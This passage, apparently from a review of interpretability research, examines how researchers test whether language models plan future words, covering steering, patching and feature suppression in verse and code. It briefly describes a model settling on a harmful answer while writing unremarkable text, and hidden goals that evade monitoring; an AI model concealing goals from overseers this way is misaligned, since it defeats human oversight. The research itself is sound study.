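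A failed patch at one position also does not rule out a plan spread over several positions. Pochinkov and colleagues raise this possibility for their own results. Hanna and Ameisen accept that if several features determine the animal, a researcher would have to change all of them. They replaced everything at the last token, so any features they missed must be at other positions, perhaps at the words "new animal character" just before it.

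To test this, a researcher could replace the activations across the whole instruction that follows the opening sentence, which is the same in every prompt, and leave the opening sentence's activations alone. If the animal then changed reliably, the model would probably have stored something about it in the instruction's activations, though this might be only the setting of the story. Replacing the opening sentence's activations too would be less informative, because the model would in effect receive the other prompt, and the animal would change whether or not the model had planned it.

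## What a changed plan must change in the text

A representation that causes the last word of a line is a plan only if it also shapes the tokens before that word. In the rewriting test, a researcher changes the represented target word, lets the model write the line, and checks whether the earlier tokens change to lead to the new target.

Three groups have published definitions of planning that could be used for such a test. All three hold that a plan affects the words before the target, but they disagree about what kind of effect is enough to show planning.

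### Three definitions

Nainani and colleagues define planning for single features, and they require two properties. A feature is a future-token encoding if it directly promotes the target word. To test this, they multiply the feature's direction, d, by the matrix W_U that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token:

token scores = W_U d

The feature qualifies if the target is among the highest-scoring tokens, which in their examples means the top ten.

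The feature has precursor influence if suppressing it early changes what follows. They subtract a multiple of d from the residual stream at an early position and let the model write on from there. Three things then have to happen:

1. The token the model was about to write changes.
2. At least one token between that one and the target changes.
3. The target disappears from the text.

Maar and colleagues divide planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of properties of the target at an early position. In backward planning, it uses that representation to generate the intermediate tokens. They call planning successful if the representation helps to cause the target and if the intermediate tokens make the target more likely.

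Hanna and Ameisen also require the same representation to meet two conditions. It must cause the model to write the target, with at least one token in between, and it must cause the model to write a context that licenses the target. The intermediate tokens license the target to the degree that they alone make it a natural continuation. An earlier version of the work, *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, calls this two-part definition "stringent".

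| | Nainani and colleagues | Maar and colleagues (successful planning) | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the representation encodes** | A token that it directly promotes | Properties of the target, such as its rhyme | The target word or concept |
| **Effect on the target** | Suppressing the feature removes it | The representation helps to cause it | The representation causes it |
| **Effect on the intermediate tokens** | They change | They make the target more likely | They license the target |

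The biggest difference is in the last row. Suppose a researcher suppresses "rabbit" in the carrot couplet and the model writes "He sat and ate it slowly in the sun". This meets all three conditions for precursor influence, since the first word and later words have changed and "rabbit" is gone. But it does not show that the original words were preparing for "rabbit". Suppressing a feature for hunger, or any disturbance large enough to disrupt the line, might have the same result.

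Requiring future-token encoding offers some protection, because the feature has to promote "rabbit" itself. But Nainani and colleagues found features that met both criteria even though only one of their top ten tokens appeared later in the text and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. The requirement could also exclude real plans. On a Spanish task, Hanna and Ameisen found features that represented the coming noun in English, so a model about to write "pulpo" would represent "octopus". A search for features that promote "pulpo" could miss these. The requirement could also exclude a planned rhyme, because Qwen3 models represent a rhyme with separate features for its vowel and its final consonant.

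Precursor influence involves removing a target, while the other two groups replace one in their experiments on verse. Replacement is the better test because it predicts a particular result. A derailed line will almost always lack "rabbit", but it is unlikely to end in "habit" unless the injected representation helped cause that ending.

Taken literally, precursor influence also excludes the shortest plans. When a model writes "an" because "accountant" comes next, there is no token between them that could change. Nainani and colleagues state that their criteria work at any distance, so they presumably did not intend this exclusion. Hanna and Ameisen treat "an" as a clear case of preparation.

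Other researchers use the word "planning" more loosely. Ma and Rui call a position a "causally active planning site" if copying in activations from another couplet redirects the line to that couplet's rhyme, whether or not the words in between change. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measures the strength of planning by R², the share of the variation in future tokens that the activations can explain. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would score very high for planning on that measure.

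### What each result supports

The table gives five possible results if a researcher injects "habit" in place of "rabbit" at the line break of the carrot couplet. The unchanged line is Claude 3.5 Haiku's original, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" when Anthropic's researchers suppressed "rabbit". The other lines are invented.

| Result | Second line | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
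| **No effect** | His hunger was like a starving rabbit | Little, unless the researcher can show that the intervention works elsewhere |
| **Only the last word swapped** | His hunger was like a starving habit | The representation causes the ending; this counts against a plan if "habit" needed preparation |
| **Words changed without preparing for the target** | His stomach growled just like a starving habit | The representation affects the intermediate tokens, but there is no sign that it guides them to the target |
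| **Text broken** | His habit habit was the habit habit | Nothing about planning |
| **A coherent new path** | His hunger was a powerful habit | A plan, if nothing else explains the new words |

When nothing changes, the vector may have been too weak or in the wrong layer, or the model may store the target at another position. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a framework for studying how models represent possible futures, notes that a failed detection is evidence about the instrument and the cases tested, and does not show that the whole model lacks the representation. A positive control makes a negative result more informative. When Ma and Rui patched every layer at the line break in Qwen3-32B, the new rhyme appeared in 1% of completions. The same patch at the last word of the first line produced it in 76%. Their method can therefore change the rhyme in this model, so its failure at the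 line break is evidence about that position.

If the words change but don't prepare for the target, the model may have prepared poorly for "habit", or the injection may just have caused a different continuation. A single line isn't enough to tell which happened.

Broken text can satisfy any definition that requires only change. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed an opening bracket in one program, the model produced a long run of "the" and "The". Such output can easily meet all three conditions for precursor influence, so Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say" and leave them out of their counts. They use the same label when the target already appears in the prompt, because the feature may then reflect the earlier word instead of a future one. Researchers who inject a new target can avoid this problem by choosing a word that is not in the prompt.

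Hanna and Ameisen separate these results by asking whether the text contains the injected word, whether it is coherent up to that word, and whether the words before it have changed to fit it. They illustrate the difference with two openings of children's stories. In "there was a day when all the day of day day day", the text is coherent up to the first "day", but the model has only put "day" where it would otherwise have written "young". In "He had a recurring dream", "recurring" leads into "dream".

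### Two routes to the last word

An injected representation can affect the last word in two ways. The model can attend to the representation directly when it chooses the last word, whatever words it has written in between. The representation can also change the intermediate tokens, which then make the new target more likely, and only this second route involves preparation.

To separate the routes, a researcher can let the model write one line normally and another with the injection, and remove the last word from each. The researcher then gives both texts back to the model, with and without the injection, and records the probability of the new target. Here is an example with invented numbers:

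| | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Old text** | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| **New text** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The whole intervention raises the probability of the target from 0.01 to 0.90, which is an increase of 0.89. It divides as follows:

direct part = 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59
part through the text = 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29
remainder = 0.89 − 0.59 − 0.29 = 0.01

For the direct part, the old text stays in place, so only the injection can raise the probability. For the part through the text, the injection is absent when the model chooses the last word, so any increase must come from the new words. The remainder is the combined effect of the injection and the new words minus the sum of their separate effects.

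Statisticians call this kind of analysis mediation. Nainani and colleagues, citing the computer scientist Judea Pearl, use a version in which a changed prompt affects the output through an activation. Here, a changed activation affects the last word through the written text.

The two parts are not exact shares of the total, and the small remainder depends on the choice of scale. The injection alone multiplies the target's odds by about 149, and the new text alone multiplies them by about 42. If these effects multiplied together, the probability with both would be about 0.98 instead of 0.90. The test for planning is whether the part through the text is clearly above zero.

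If only the last word changes, the words before it are the same in the old and new texts, so this part is exactly zero. It is also about zero if the earlier words change without preparing for the target, because "habit" is then no more likely after the new words than after the old ones. In both cases, the text could still end in "habit" most of the time while the injection is in place, so the researcher has to remove the injection to find out whether the earlier words make "habit" more likely on their own.

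The direct part could also be zero, with the representation acting only through the text. This would still meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which do not specify a route. However, it would be harder to rule out that the model had stored only a topic or mood that happened to lead to the target.

Hanna and Ameisen came close to this design in their work on couplets. They removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then had each model complete each line with and without steering. But they scored the steered runs on the new rhyme and the unsteered runs on the old one, so the scores do not show how often the new text leads to the new rhyme without steering. That figure is needed to measure how much of the effect of steering comes through the text.

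Researchers also have to decide whether the model can still see the first line. If it can, the old rhyme competes with the new target and may hide some of the preparation. Maar and colleagues remove the first line. For example, they delete "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and have the model supply a last word with no sign that the line belongs to a couplet. The regeneration rate is how often the new word belongs to the intended rhyme family. They compare this rate with how often other rhyme families turn up, because some endings are common in any text. Removing the first line makes the regeneration rate a purer measure of licensing, but the rate does not show how much the new words contributed in the original run, where the first line was present.

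### Targets that need no preparation

The rewriting test cannot detect a plan if the old and new targets call for the same words before them. Suppose a researcher injects "Dallas" while a model is completing "The capital of Texas", and it writes "is Dallas" instead of "is Austin". The word "is" has not changed, but it suits both cities equally well. A model that chose every word to suit its target would write the same thing as one that stored the answer and used it only at the end. The part of the injection's effect that passes through the text would be zero for both models.

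Unchanged text is therefore evidence against a plan only if the new target needed different words before it. Writing "is" before "Austin" is not evidence either way, because the verb does not depend on the city. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tasks, the verb does depend on the number after it. The model has to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and some of the smaller Qwen3 models wrote "are" and then "1 dog". These models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number when given either verb, so writing "are" is evidence that they did not plan backward from the number.

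Before injecting a new target, a researcher can estimate how much the earlier words need to prepare for it. For a couplet, the researcher could have the model write second lines to follow first lines that call for the new rhyme. If those second lines, without their last words, make the new target much more likely than the old text does, a model that planned would have a reason to change its words. Otherwise, unchanged text would not be surprising. This will often be a matter of degree. "Small, curious" suits a fox a little better than an elephant, but it could describe most animals.

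The text can also stay the same when the injection changes the model's probabilities. Maar and colleagues therefore compare the next-token probabilities with and without steering at each position in the second line. They count the positions where the most likely token differs and the positions where the two distributions are far apart. In one line by Gemma3-27B, steering towards words ending in *-ight* changed the most likely word after "Now" from "it" to "all", although the two distributions were still similar overall. These measures can detect an influence that isn't visible in the finished line, but they don't show whether it helps the model reach the target.

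### Whether the definition is too narrow

A definition that requires preparation excludes some of what people ordinarily call planning. Someone who intends to announce their resignation at the end of a meeting has a plan even if nothing they say before then leads up to it. A model could likewise settle on a harmful answer and write unremarkable text before giving it. Anyone monitoring the model would want to know about this, but the rewriting test would miss it.

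Without the requirement that a changed goal must change the words before it, far too much would count as planning, including any answer, such as "Austin", that a model looked up a few words early. Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal and in what order, and object that most earlier work on language models looked only for the goal. Sion draws on a taxonomy from psychology that separates simulation, prediction, intention and planning. In the everyday sense of these words, a stored "Austin" that has no effect on "is" is more like an intention than a plan. It seems better to report such cases as forward planning only. A monitor can still learn from them that the model has stored a goal.

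The requirement that the preparation must work is harder to defend. People often plan badly, and a model might choose words to reach "habit" but choose them poorly. Hanna and Ameisen's definition excludes this case, whereas Maar and colleagues could call it unsuccessful backward planning. In practice, though, failed preparation looks the same as an accidental disturbance. Even a poor planner should make its targets somewhat more likely on average, so it is reasonable to require success over many lines but not in every one.

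Under these definitions, the preparation can be a single word, as with "an" before "accountant", but it can also be a whole chain of reasoning. Maar and colleagues mention models that researchers had biased towards a wrong answer and that then wrote out reasoning to justify it. They count this as backward planning because the answer comes last and shapes the steps before it.

A more serious limit is that the rewriting test needs a target that a researcher can identify and replace. Hanna and Ameisen recognise that a hidden goal might drive a model's behaviour without any single token revealing it. They suggest finding a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, and tracing what causes it. A researcher could also try replacing that direction, but would need another way to judge whether the text leads to the new goal, since there would be no last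 word to predict.

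## Injecting or suppressing a goal word in verse and code

The best-known attempt to replace a target word is still the carrot couplet. Before changing anything in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced where the finished word "rabbit" had come from. They used an attribution graph, which maps how strongly each active feature pushes on later features and on the output. Working back from "rabbit", they found this chain:

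1. Features active at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for words with a similar ending sound.
2. These rhyme features activate features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Both are active at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line.
3. When the model reaches the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features at the line break help to activate features that make it write "rabbit".

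The graph describes a substitute for Claude built from 30 million transcoder features, so it only suggests how Claude itself works. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed these features in Claude.

### Suppressing "rabbit"

When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the second line changed as follows, with the new words in bold:

| | Second line |
|---|---|
| **Original** | His hunger was like a starving rabbit |
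| **"rabbit" suppressed** | His hunger was **a powerful habit** |

The model also changed the words before the last one. Swapping only the last word would have given the unnatural "like a starving habit". The researchers did not have to inject "habit", because the model already represented it as a candidate and used it once they removed the other target.

They also made a separate attribution graph for "like", one of the words between the line break and "rabbit". In it, the "rabbit" features at the line break promote features that are usually active just before phrases such as "like a". If the graph is right, the model wrote "like" partly because a comparison was a good way to reach "rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" did remove "like". This is better evidence of planning than the rewritten line alone, because it traces the target's influence on a particular earlier word.

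### Injecting "green" and "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues also tried a target word that nothing in the couplet suggested. They took a feature for "green" from another poem, where it had played the same role as "rabbit", and added it at the line break of the carrot couplet. According to Anthropic, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed.

Next, they injected "green" and "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The table shows the four successful examples they published. Bold marks the words that differ from the original line.

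| First line | Version | Second line |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light, | Original | Illuminating the peaceful night |
| | "rabbit" | Illuminating the **path of a lone white rabbit** |
| | "green" | **Upon the meadow's verdant green** |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall, | Original | Nature's symphony, enchanting us all |
| | "rabbit" | **Soft and slow like a timid hare** |
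| | "green" | **And all the world is wet and green** |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight, | Original | Stacked to the ceiling, a bibliophile's might |
| | "rabbit" | **Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit** |
| | "green" | **Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green** |
| There once was a bot named Claude, | Original | Whose responses were never flawed |
| | "rabbit" | **Who loved to chat like a rabbit** |
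| | "green" | **who tried to be helpful and green** |

In seven of the eight new lines, the model rewrote everything. Some of the new words clearly lead to the new ending. A meadow makes "green" a natural word to use, and pages that "hop and bounce" prepare for an animal that does the same. Other lines prepare much less for their endings. Almost any adjective could follow "who tried to be helpful and", and "green" is a strange choice.

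The regeneration rate that Maar and colleagues use would measure this difference. If a researcher removed the injection, deleted the last word of each new line and had the model fill it in again, the model would probably often supply "rabbit" after "hop and bounce like a", but would rarely supply "green" after "helpful and". Lindsey and colleagues do not report this rate. Their 70% figure counts only last words, so it measures how often the injected feature caused the ending, but not how often the earlier words in the line led up to it.

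The line about the "timid hare" appears among the successes although it does not contain the word "rabbit", so the injected feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word. The published lines therefore fit two explanations of "hop and bounce". The model may have chosen these words because they lead to "rabbit", or the injection may have made everything related to rabbits more likely, including hopping.

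### An effect only at the line break

In another test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one token position at a time, and measured whether the last word changed. It changed only when they intervened at the line break.

This counts against a simple form of improvisation, in which the model chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line. If it did, adding "green" near the end should work at least as well as adding it before the line begins. The result also makes it unlikely that the vectors disturb the model wherever they are added.

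However, the test covers only one poem, and it seems to have kept the words of the second line fixed, since Lindsey and colleagues describe resampling the whole line as a further step. If so, the test shows the positions from which the stored word influences the ending, but not those from which it influences the words in between.

In the experiments where the model rewrote the line, the researchers drew 500 samples per intervention to estimate the probability of each last word. They published example lines for the most likely endings but did not report how many lines had changed to suit the new word.

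Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their transcoder missed the features or because the model does not always plan. They present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and acknowledge that their tools biased which cases they chose. They note that some of the effects their graphs predict are bound to appear, because the intervention holds activations in the earlier layers at set values. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

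### Newer Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have since tested two newer models in ways that changed intermediate tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. A researcher can then edit the description and steer the model with the difference that the edit makes:

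Δ = activation from the edited description − activation from the original description

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the model's own activation, ‖h‖ is its length and α sets the strength. At the line break, the description mentioned rabbits several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and steered at that token only. In their main example, the line became:

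His hunger was like a **ferocious mouse**

The adjective changed along with the noun, but this does not look like preparation, since "a starving mouse" would have been at least as natural. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings and about equally frequent, though the steering worked only about half the time. Some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that their edit did not produce a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that they may have steered at the wrong layer, the plan may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructed activation may be inaccurate.

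The example has two further problems. The edit replaced the food as well as the animal, so it changed the couplet's topic and not just its target word. Before the edit, Opus 4.6 also wrote the same second line as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic had published that line in March 2025, so the newer model may have learned it from its training data. In that case, "rabbit" at the line break could be part of a remembered couplet rather than a rhyme planned for the new line.

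A different couplet gives a cleaner result. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in activation space that makes the model more likely to write that token now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. To exchange one word for another, the researchers measure how much of each word's direction an activation contains and swap the two amounts:

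h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ swaps them. The rest of the activation stays the same.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap changed the target but kept the rhyme. "Morning" suits "light" much better than "fight", so unlike "ferocious", it is a word one would expect from a model preparing for the new target.

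The researchers made the swap at every token position, including the one where the model chose "morning". The result therefore shows that the model's representation of a later word can affect the word before it, but not that the model had stored its choice at the line break. The evidence is also limited to one couplet, in which one intermediate word changed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper for general readers, describes the whole line as changing, which is more than this example supports.

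### Reproducing the result in small open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, so an independent test needs open models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. "Prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for an early decision that no later layer corrects.

Gemma never rhymed when given a single line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after an introductory couplet. Jacopin therefore used four-line poems that stop just before the last word. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth stops after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words rhyming with "about" and added a feature for "around", intervening at one token position at a time.

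At nearly every position, the probability of "around" stayed at about 0.00000005. At the last token of the prompt, it rose to 0.457. Jacopin then repeated the test with other poems and other words:

| Model and number of features | Combinations of poem and new word | Strongest effect at the last token | New word reached at least 10% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B, 426,000** | 136 | 95 (70%) | 9 |
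| **Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million** | 264 | 164 (62%) | 16 |
| **Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000** | 47 | 40 (85%) | 4 |

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, presented this as a replication of Anthropic's finding. In July, Jacopin added a correction explaining that the intervention works in these models at the last token of the prompt, right next to the target word, while Anthropic's works at the line break. The same intervention at the line break does nothing in the open models.

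When the intervention is at the last token of the prompt, the model has no intermediate tokens left to write, so the experiment can't show whether a new target changes them. A model that improvised every rhyme could give the same result. Jacopin's paper compares its localization rates with Anthropic's 70%, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic's is the share of new lines that ended in the injected word, while Jacopin's is the share of tests in which the strongest effect, however weak, was at the last token.

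Jacopin also tried six other methods of redirecting the rhyme in Gemma, including steering vectors and patching, but all failed. Jacopin originally concluded that only transcoder features could redirect the rhyme. The correction limits this claim to the six methods tested and cites Maar and colleagues, who shifted rhymes with simple steering vectors.

### Letting the small models write the whole line

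A follow-up study, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), comes closer to a rewriting test. It used seven combinations of model, feature set and rhyme, with four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In all seven, the intervention worked at a single position, which was the last token of the prompt in six combinations and the token before it in the other. Only two combinations made the new word probable enough to change what the model would normally write.

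Random features also tended to have their strongest effect at the last token, but their effects were much weaker, reaching a probability of at most 0.0000036 in Gemma, compared with 0.48 for the rhyme feature. We can therefore learn little about rhyme from where the effect is strongest, because any vector added at the last token has a direct path to the next word.

Jacopin then steered the models at the line break before the last line and had them write the whole line. This produced 8,640 lines across all conditions. In one set of 720, the injected word became the first word of the line 703 times and the rhyme at the end didn't change, so the models wrote the injected word immediately rather than later in the line.

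The choice of features may explain part of this result. Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues worked back from a finished line to find features that had contributed to its ending. A feature that makes the model write "around" as soon as possible is poorly suited to testing whether the model can delay "around" until the end of the line. Jacopin also examined all the active features at the line break, and those promoting the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. But this check was also based on the words that features promote directly.

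The last experiment avoids the problem because it uses no features. Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem whose third line ended in a different rhyme. The models then wrote 1,260 lines, and 11 of them used the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 1.4%. This is good evidence that these models do not keep a usable rhyme at the line break, and it matches what Ma and Rui found with the same kind of replacement in the much larger Qwen3-32B.

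This does not settle whether the models plan from some other position. Hanna and Ameisen steered rhyme features in the Qwen3 family and measured how many tokens the new line shared with the old one before they diverged. Steering changed the intermediate tokens more than random sampling did in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

### A search for plans in Gemma-2-2B

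In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the target. Nainani and colleagues instead searched Gemma-2-2B for features that might be plans and suppressed them. This let them study tasks beyond verse where nobody knows the target in advance.

Testing everything would take far too long. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens has roughly 42 million combinations of layer, feature and position. (The paper gives a tenth of this, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The search narrows them down as follows:

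1. Take the token that the model is about to write and estimate how much each feature contributes to it. Keep a small set that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction when all other features are zero. This usually leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations.
2. From these, keep only features that directly promote some token that the model writes later. Group the features that promote the same later token from the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members on average.
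3. Suppress each group at several strengths and let the model continue. The group is a candidate plan if it meets the three conditions for precursor influence and the output still makes sense.
4. For each candidate, work backwards to find the earliest feature whose suppression still removes the target.
5. Suppress the remaining features just before the target. If this changes the target although earlier suppression did not, count the case as improvisation.

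In step 3, the researchers subtract the summed directions of the group from the residual stream:

x_new = x − α(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)

On the carrot couplet, where Gemma ends its line with "a crunchy habit", no group passed. Nainani and colleagues then examined the roughly 26,000 combinations behind the word "habit" by hand. Some of the features respond to sounds such as "et", and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Together these features explain the word quite well without a plan, since a habit is a kind of compulsion and the word has the right sound. Suppressing the "habit" features earlier in the line left the tokens in between unchanged, unlike in Claude. The explanation without a plan is more credible because Jacopin found no stored rhyme in similarly small models using patching, which does not depend on features.

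### Three supposed plans in code

Nainani and colleagues found more signs of planning in code. They analysed the first 60 exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma solved from Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of short Python exercises with tests for correctness. The search found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 received neither label.

They describe three of the planning cases in detail:

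| Exercise | Supposed target | Original code | Code after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sort pairs by their second value** | `1` | `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])` | `sorted(marks)` |
| **Find the nth tetrahedral number** | `2` | `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6` | `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` |
| **Form the largest number from a list of digits** | `sort` | begins `digits.sort()` | begins `max_num = 0` |

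All three new programs fail the tests but are sensible Python, so the suppression did not just break the model. It changed the code well before where the target would have appeared.

In the sorting exercise, the first change is from a comma to a closing bracket. Nainani and colleagues argue that the model writes the comma because it is planning to write "1", and closes the bracket when this plan is gone. But sorting by any chosen value requires the comma. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second value of a pair, and replacing "1" with "2" to sort by a third value would leave the code before the number unchanged. The comma introduces a sorting rule, and the experiment does not show that the model writes it in preparation for "1" in particular.

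The same limit applies to all the code results. Suppression shows that the original program depended on something in those features, but not that a new target would have led to a new program suited to it. Without its target, the model has to write something else, and that may be whatever code was next most likely.

The tetrahedral-number case has a more basic problem. Tetrahedral numbers count the balls in a triangular pyramid (1, 4, 10, 20, 35 and so on), and the original formula is correct. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in this formula back to layer 0 at the word "find" in the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number". Attention never draws on later positions, so the activations at "find" would be identical if the instruction went on to ask for the nth prime. The feature at that point therefore can't be a plan for this formula.

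One possible reason suppressing the target changed the program is that the suppression added something new to the activation at "find". The researchers subtracted a large multiple of a direction that promotes the target, and every later position could use the altered activation. This may have made the model less likely to write the target later, even if it had not yet planned anything at "find".

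The new program is consistent with this explanation. It is set up to compute each tetrahedral number from the previous one, but it adds 1 instead of n(n + 1)/2. The correct version of this method also needs a "2", so a model that had become less likely to write "2" would struggle with either approach. It is also unclear which target the researchers suppressed. Their main text gives it as "2", but the appendix lists "1", which already appears in the prompt. Under their rules, a target in the prompt would make the case "can't say". The appendix entry may be a copying mistake.

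The plan in the sorting exercise also starts in layer 0, at the word "sorted". The instruction to use the second value comes before this word, so attention in layer 0 could bring that information to "sorted". One layer may be enough to associate "second" with "1", but it allows little computation for working out how to write the program.

The exercise about the largest number is the most convincing of the three. The feature for "sort" is in layer 17, at the last token before the model starts writing code, so the model has read the whole task and had many layers to process it. Without the feature, the model no longer begins with `digits`, which leads to `.sort()`, and instead writes a complete program that finds the largest single digit. Only a dot separates `digits` from `sort`, so this would be a very short plan, like choosing "an" before "accountant".

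The "can't say" cases show how easily suppression can mislead. In an exercise about divisible numbers, suppressing features for "for" removed the word from the rest of the program, but "for" had already appeared in the prompt. At another point in the exercise about the largest number, suppressing features for a minus sign produced a long string of quotation marks. Nainani and colleagues would still have to rule out subtler disturbances that leave the code readable in the cases they counted as planning.

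### The base model and competing targets

Nainani and colleagues also ran the 24 labelled exercises on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not had instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. If the two groups were equally hard for the base model, all six failures would fall in the planning group only about 1% of the time.

The groups may not have been equally hard, though. An exercise in which suppressing one feature ruins the program may simply offer more ways to go wrong. The instruction-tuned model's perfect score doesn't show whether the groups were equally hard, because the researchers selected only exercises it could solve.

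The researchers also found signs of planning in the base model, and conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice of targets rather than creating the ability to plan. Their best example is again the tetrahedral-number exercise. The base model had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and wrote the incorrect formula 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula.

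Of the code results, this is the most similar to the change from "rabbit" to "habit". Removing one supposed target led the model to write a different program, which worked. But the incorrect formula already contained a "2", so the model did not need to write different code to reach "2". Making a minus sign less likely would also rule out the incorrect formula directly, whether or not the model had planned either version.

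Injecting a new target would be a better test. For the tetrahedral numbers, a researcher could inject "range", which does not appear in the prompt and belongs to a different correct solution:

`sum(i * (i + 1) // 2 for i in range(1, n + 1))`

To reach "range" this way, the model would have to change its code from the first token, and the exercise's tests would show whether the new program worked.

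## Whether the rewritten words lead to the new rhyme

A few couplets can show that changing the target sometimes changes the words before it, but measuring how often those words lead to the new target takes many couplets and a way to score them. Two studies presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 attempted this with open models and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues found that steered lines suit their new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines suit theirs, and they call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with one billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen found that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time but seldom plan far ahead.

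### Steering towards a rhyme family

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each model, except for Qwen3-32B, which has no public base version. They chose ten rhyme families, or groups of words that rhyme, such as "king" and "ring". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family, 85 for computing the steering vectors and 20 for testing them.

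They checked the 85 lines by hand and replaced any that had the wrong rhyme. If too many lines in a family ended in the same word, they replaced the whole set with five lines for each of 17 different words. Otherwise the vector might have represented that word instead of the rhyme.

They then formed 20 pairs of an old and a new rhyme family, so that each family was the target twice. For each layer and token position, the steering vector was 1.5 times the difference between the average activations for the two rhymes. (The formula in the paper has sums where the text describes means.) They added the vector in that layer at one token of the first line and added nothing in the second line.

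For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position with the strongest effect on the rhyme. If they chose these using the test lines, their rates for the new rhyme may be slightly too high. This matters less for the earlier words, because the choice was not based on changes in those words.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers, but steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B. Ma and Rui repeated this with their own couplets and found a similar pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the line break had almost no effect, although steering at the last word worked.

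Where the vector is added affects what a successful change of rhyme can show. Low in the network, the model has barely begun to process the last word, so adding the vector there may just make it treat "wing" as if it were a word like "light". Even a model that improvised every rhyme would then end its line differently. Almost all the models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they normally produced the old one, but this does not show that they had planned it. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, where steering worked clearly less well.

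The target in these experiments is also a sound rather than a word, and it is hard to see how a line could prepare for a sound. "Bathed in a golden" leads to "light" but not to "fight" or "kite", which have the same rhyme. The earlier words can lead to the rhyme only if the model narrows the rhyming words down to one or a few before it reaches the end of the line.

Steering towards single words was harder. Maar had planned to repeat all the experiments with specific words, according to his page on Manifund, a site where researchers raise money for projects. The paper describes in detail a small test whose first lines strongly suggested either "night" or "light". Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma2-9B and 50% in Gemma3-27B. Maar and colleagues think that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

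### The regeneration rate

Maar and colleagues use the regeneration rate to test whether the new words lead to the new rhyme. The model writes 50 second lines for each of the 20 test lines, which gives 1,000 couplets for each rhyme family without steering and 1,000 for each pair with steering. The researchers then give the model each second line alone, without its last word, and count how often the word it supplies belongs to the intended rhyme family.

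The steering vector was attached to a token in the first line, so removing that line also removes the steering. If the model still produces the new rhyme, the remaining words must be the cause.

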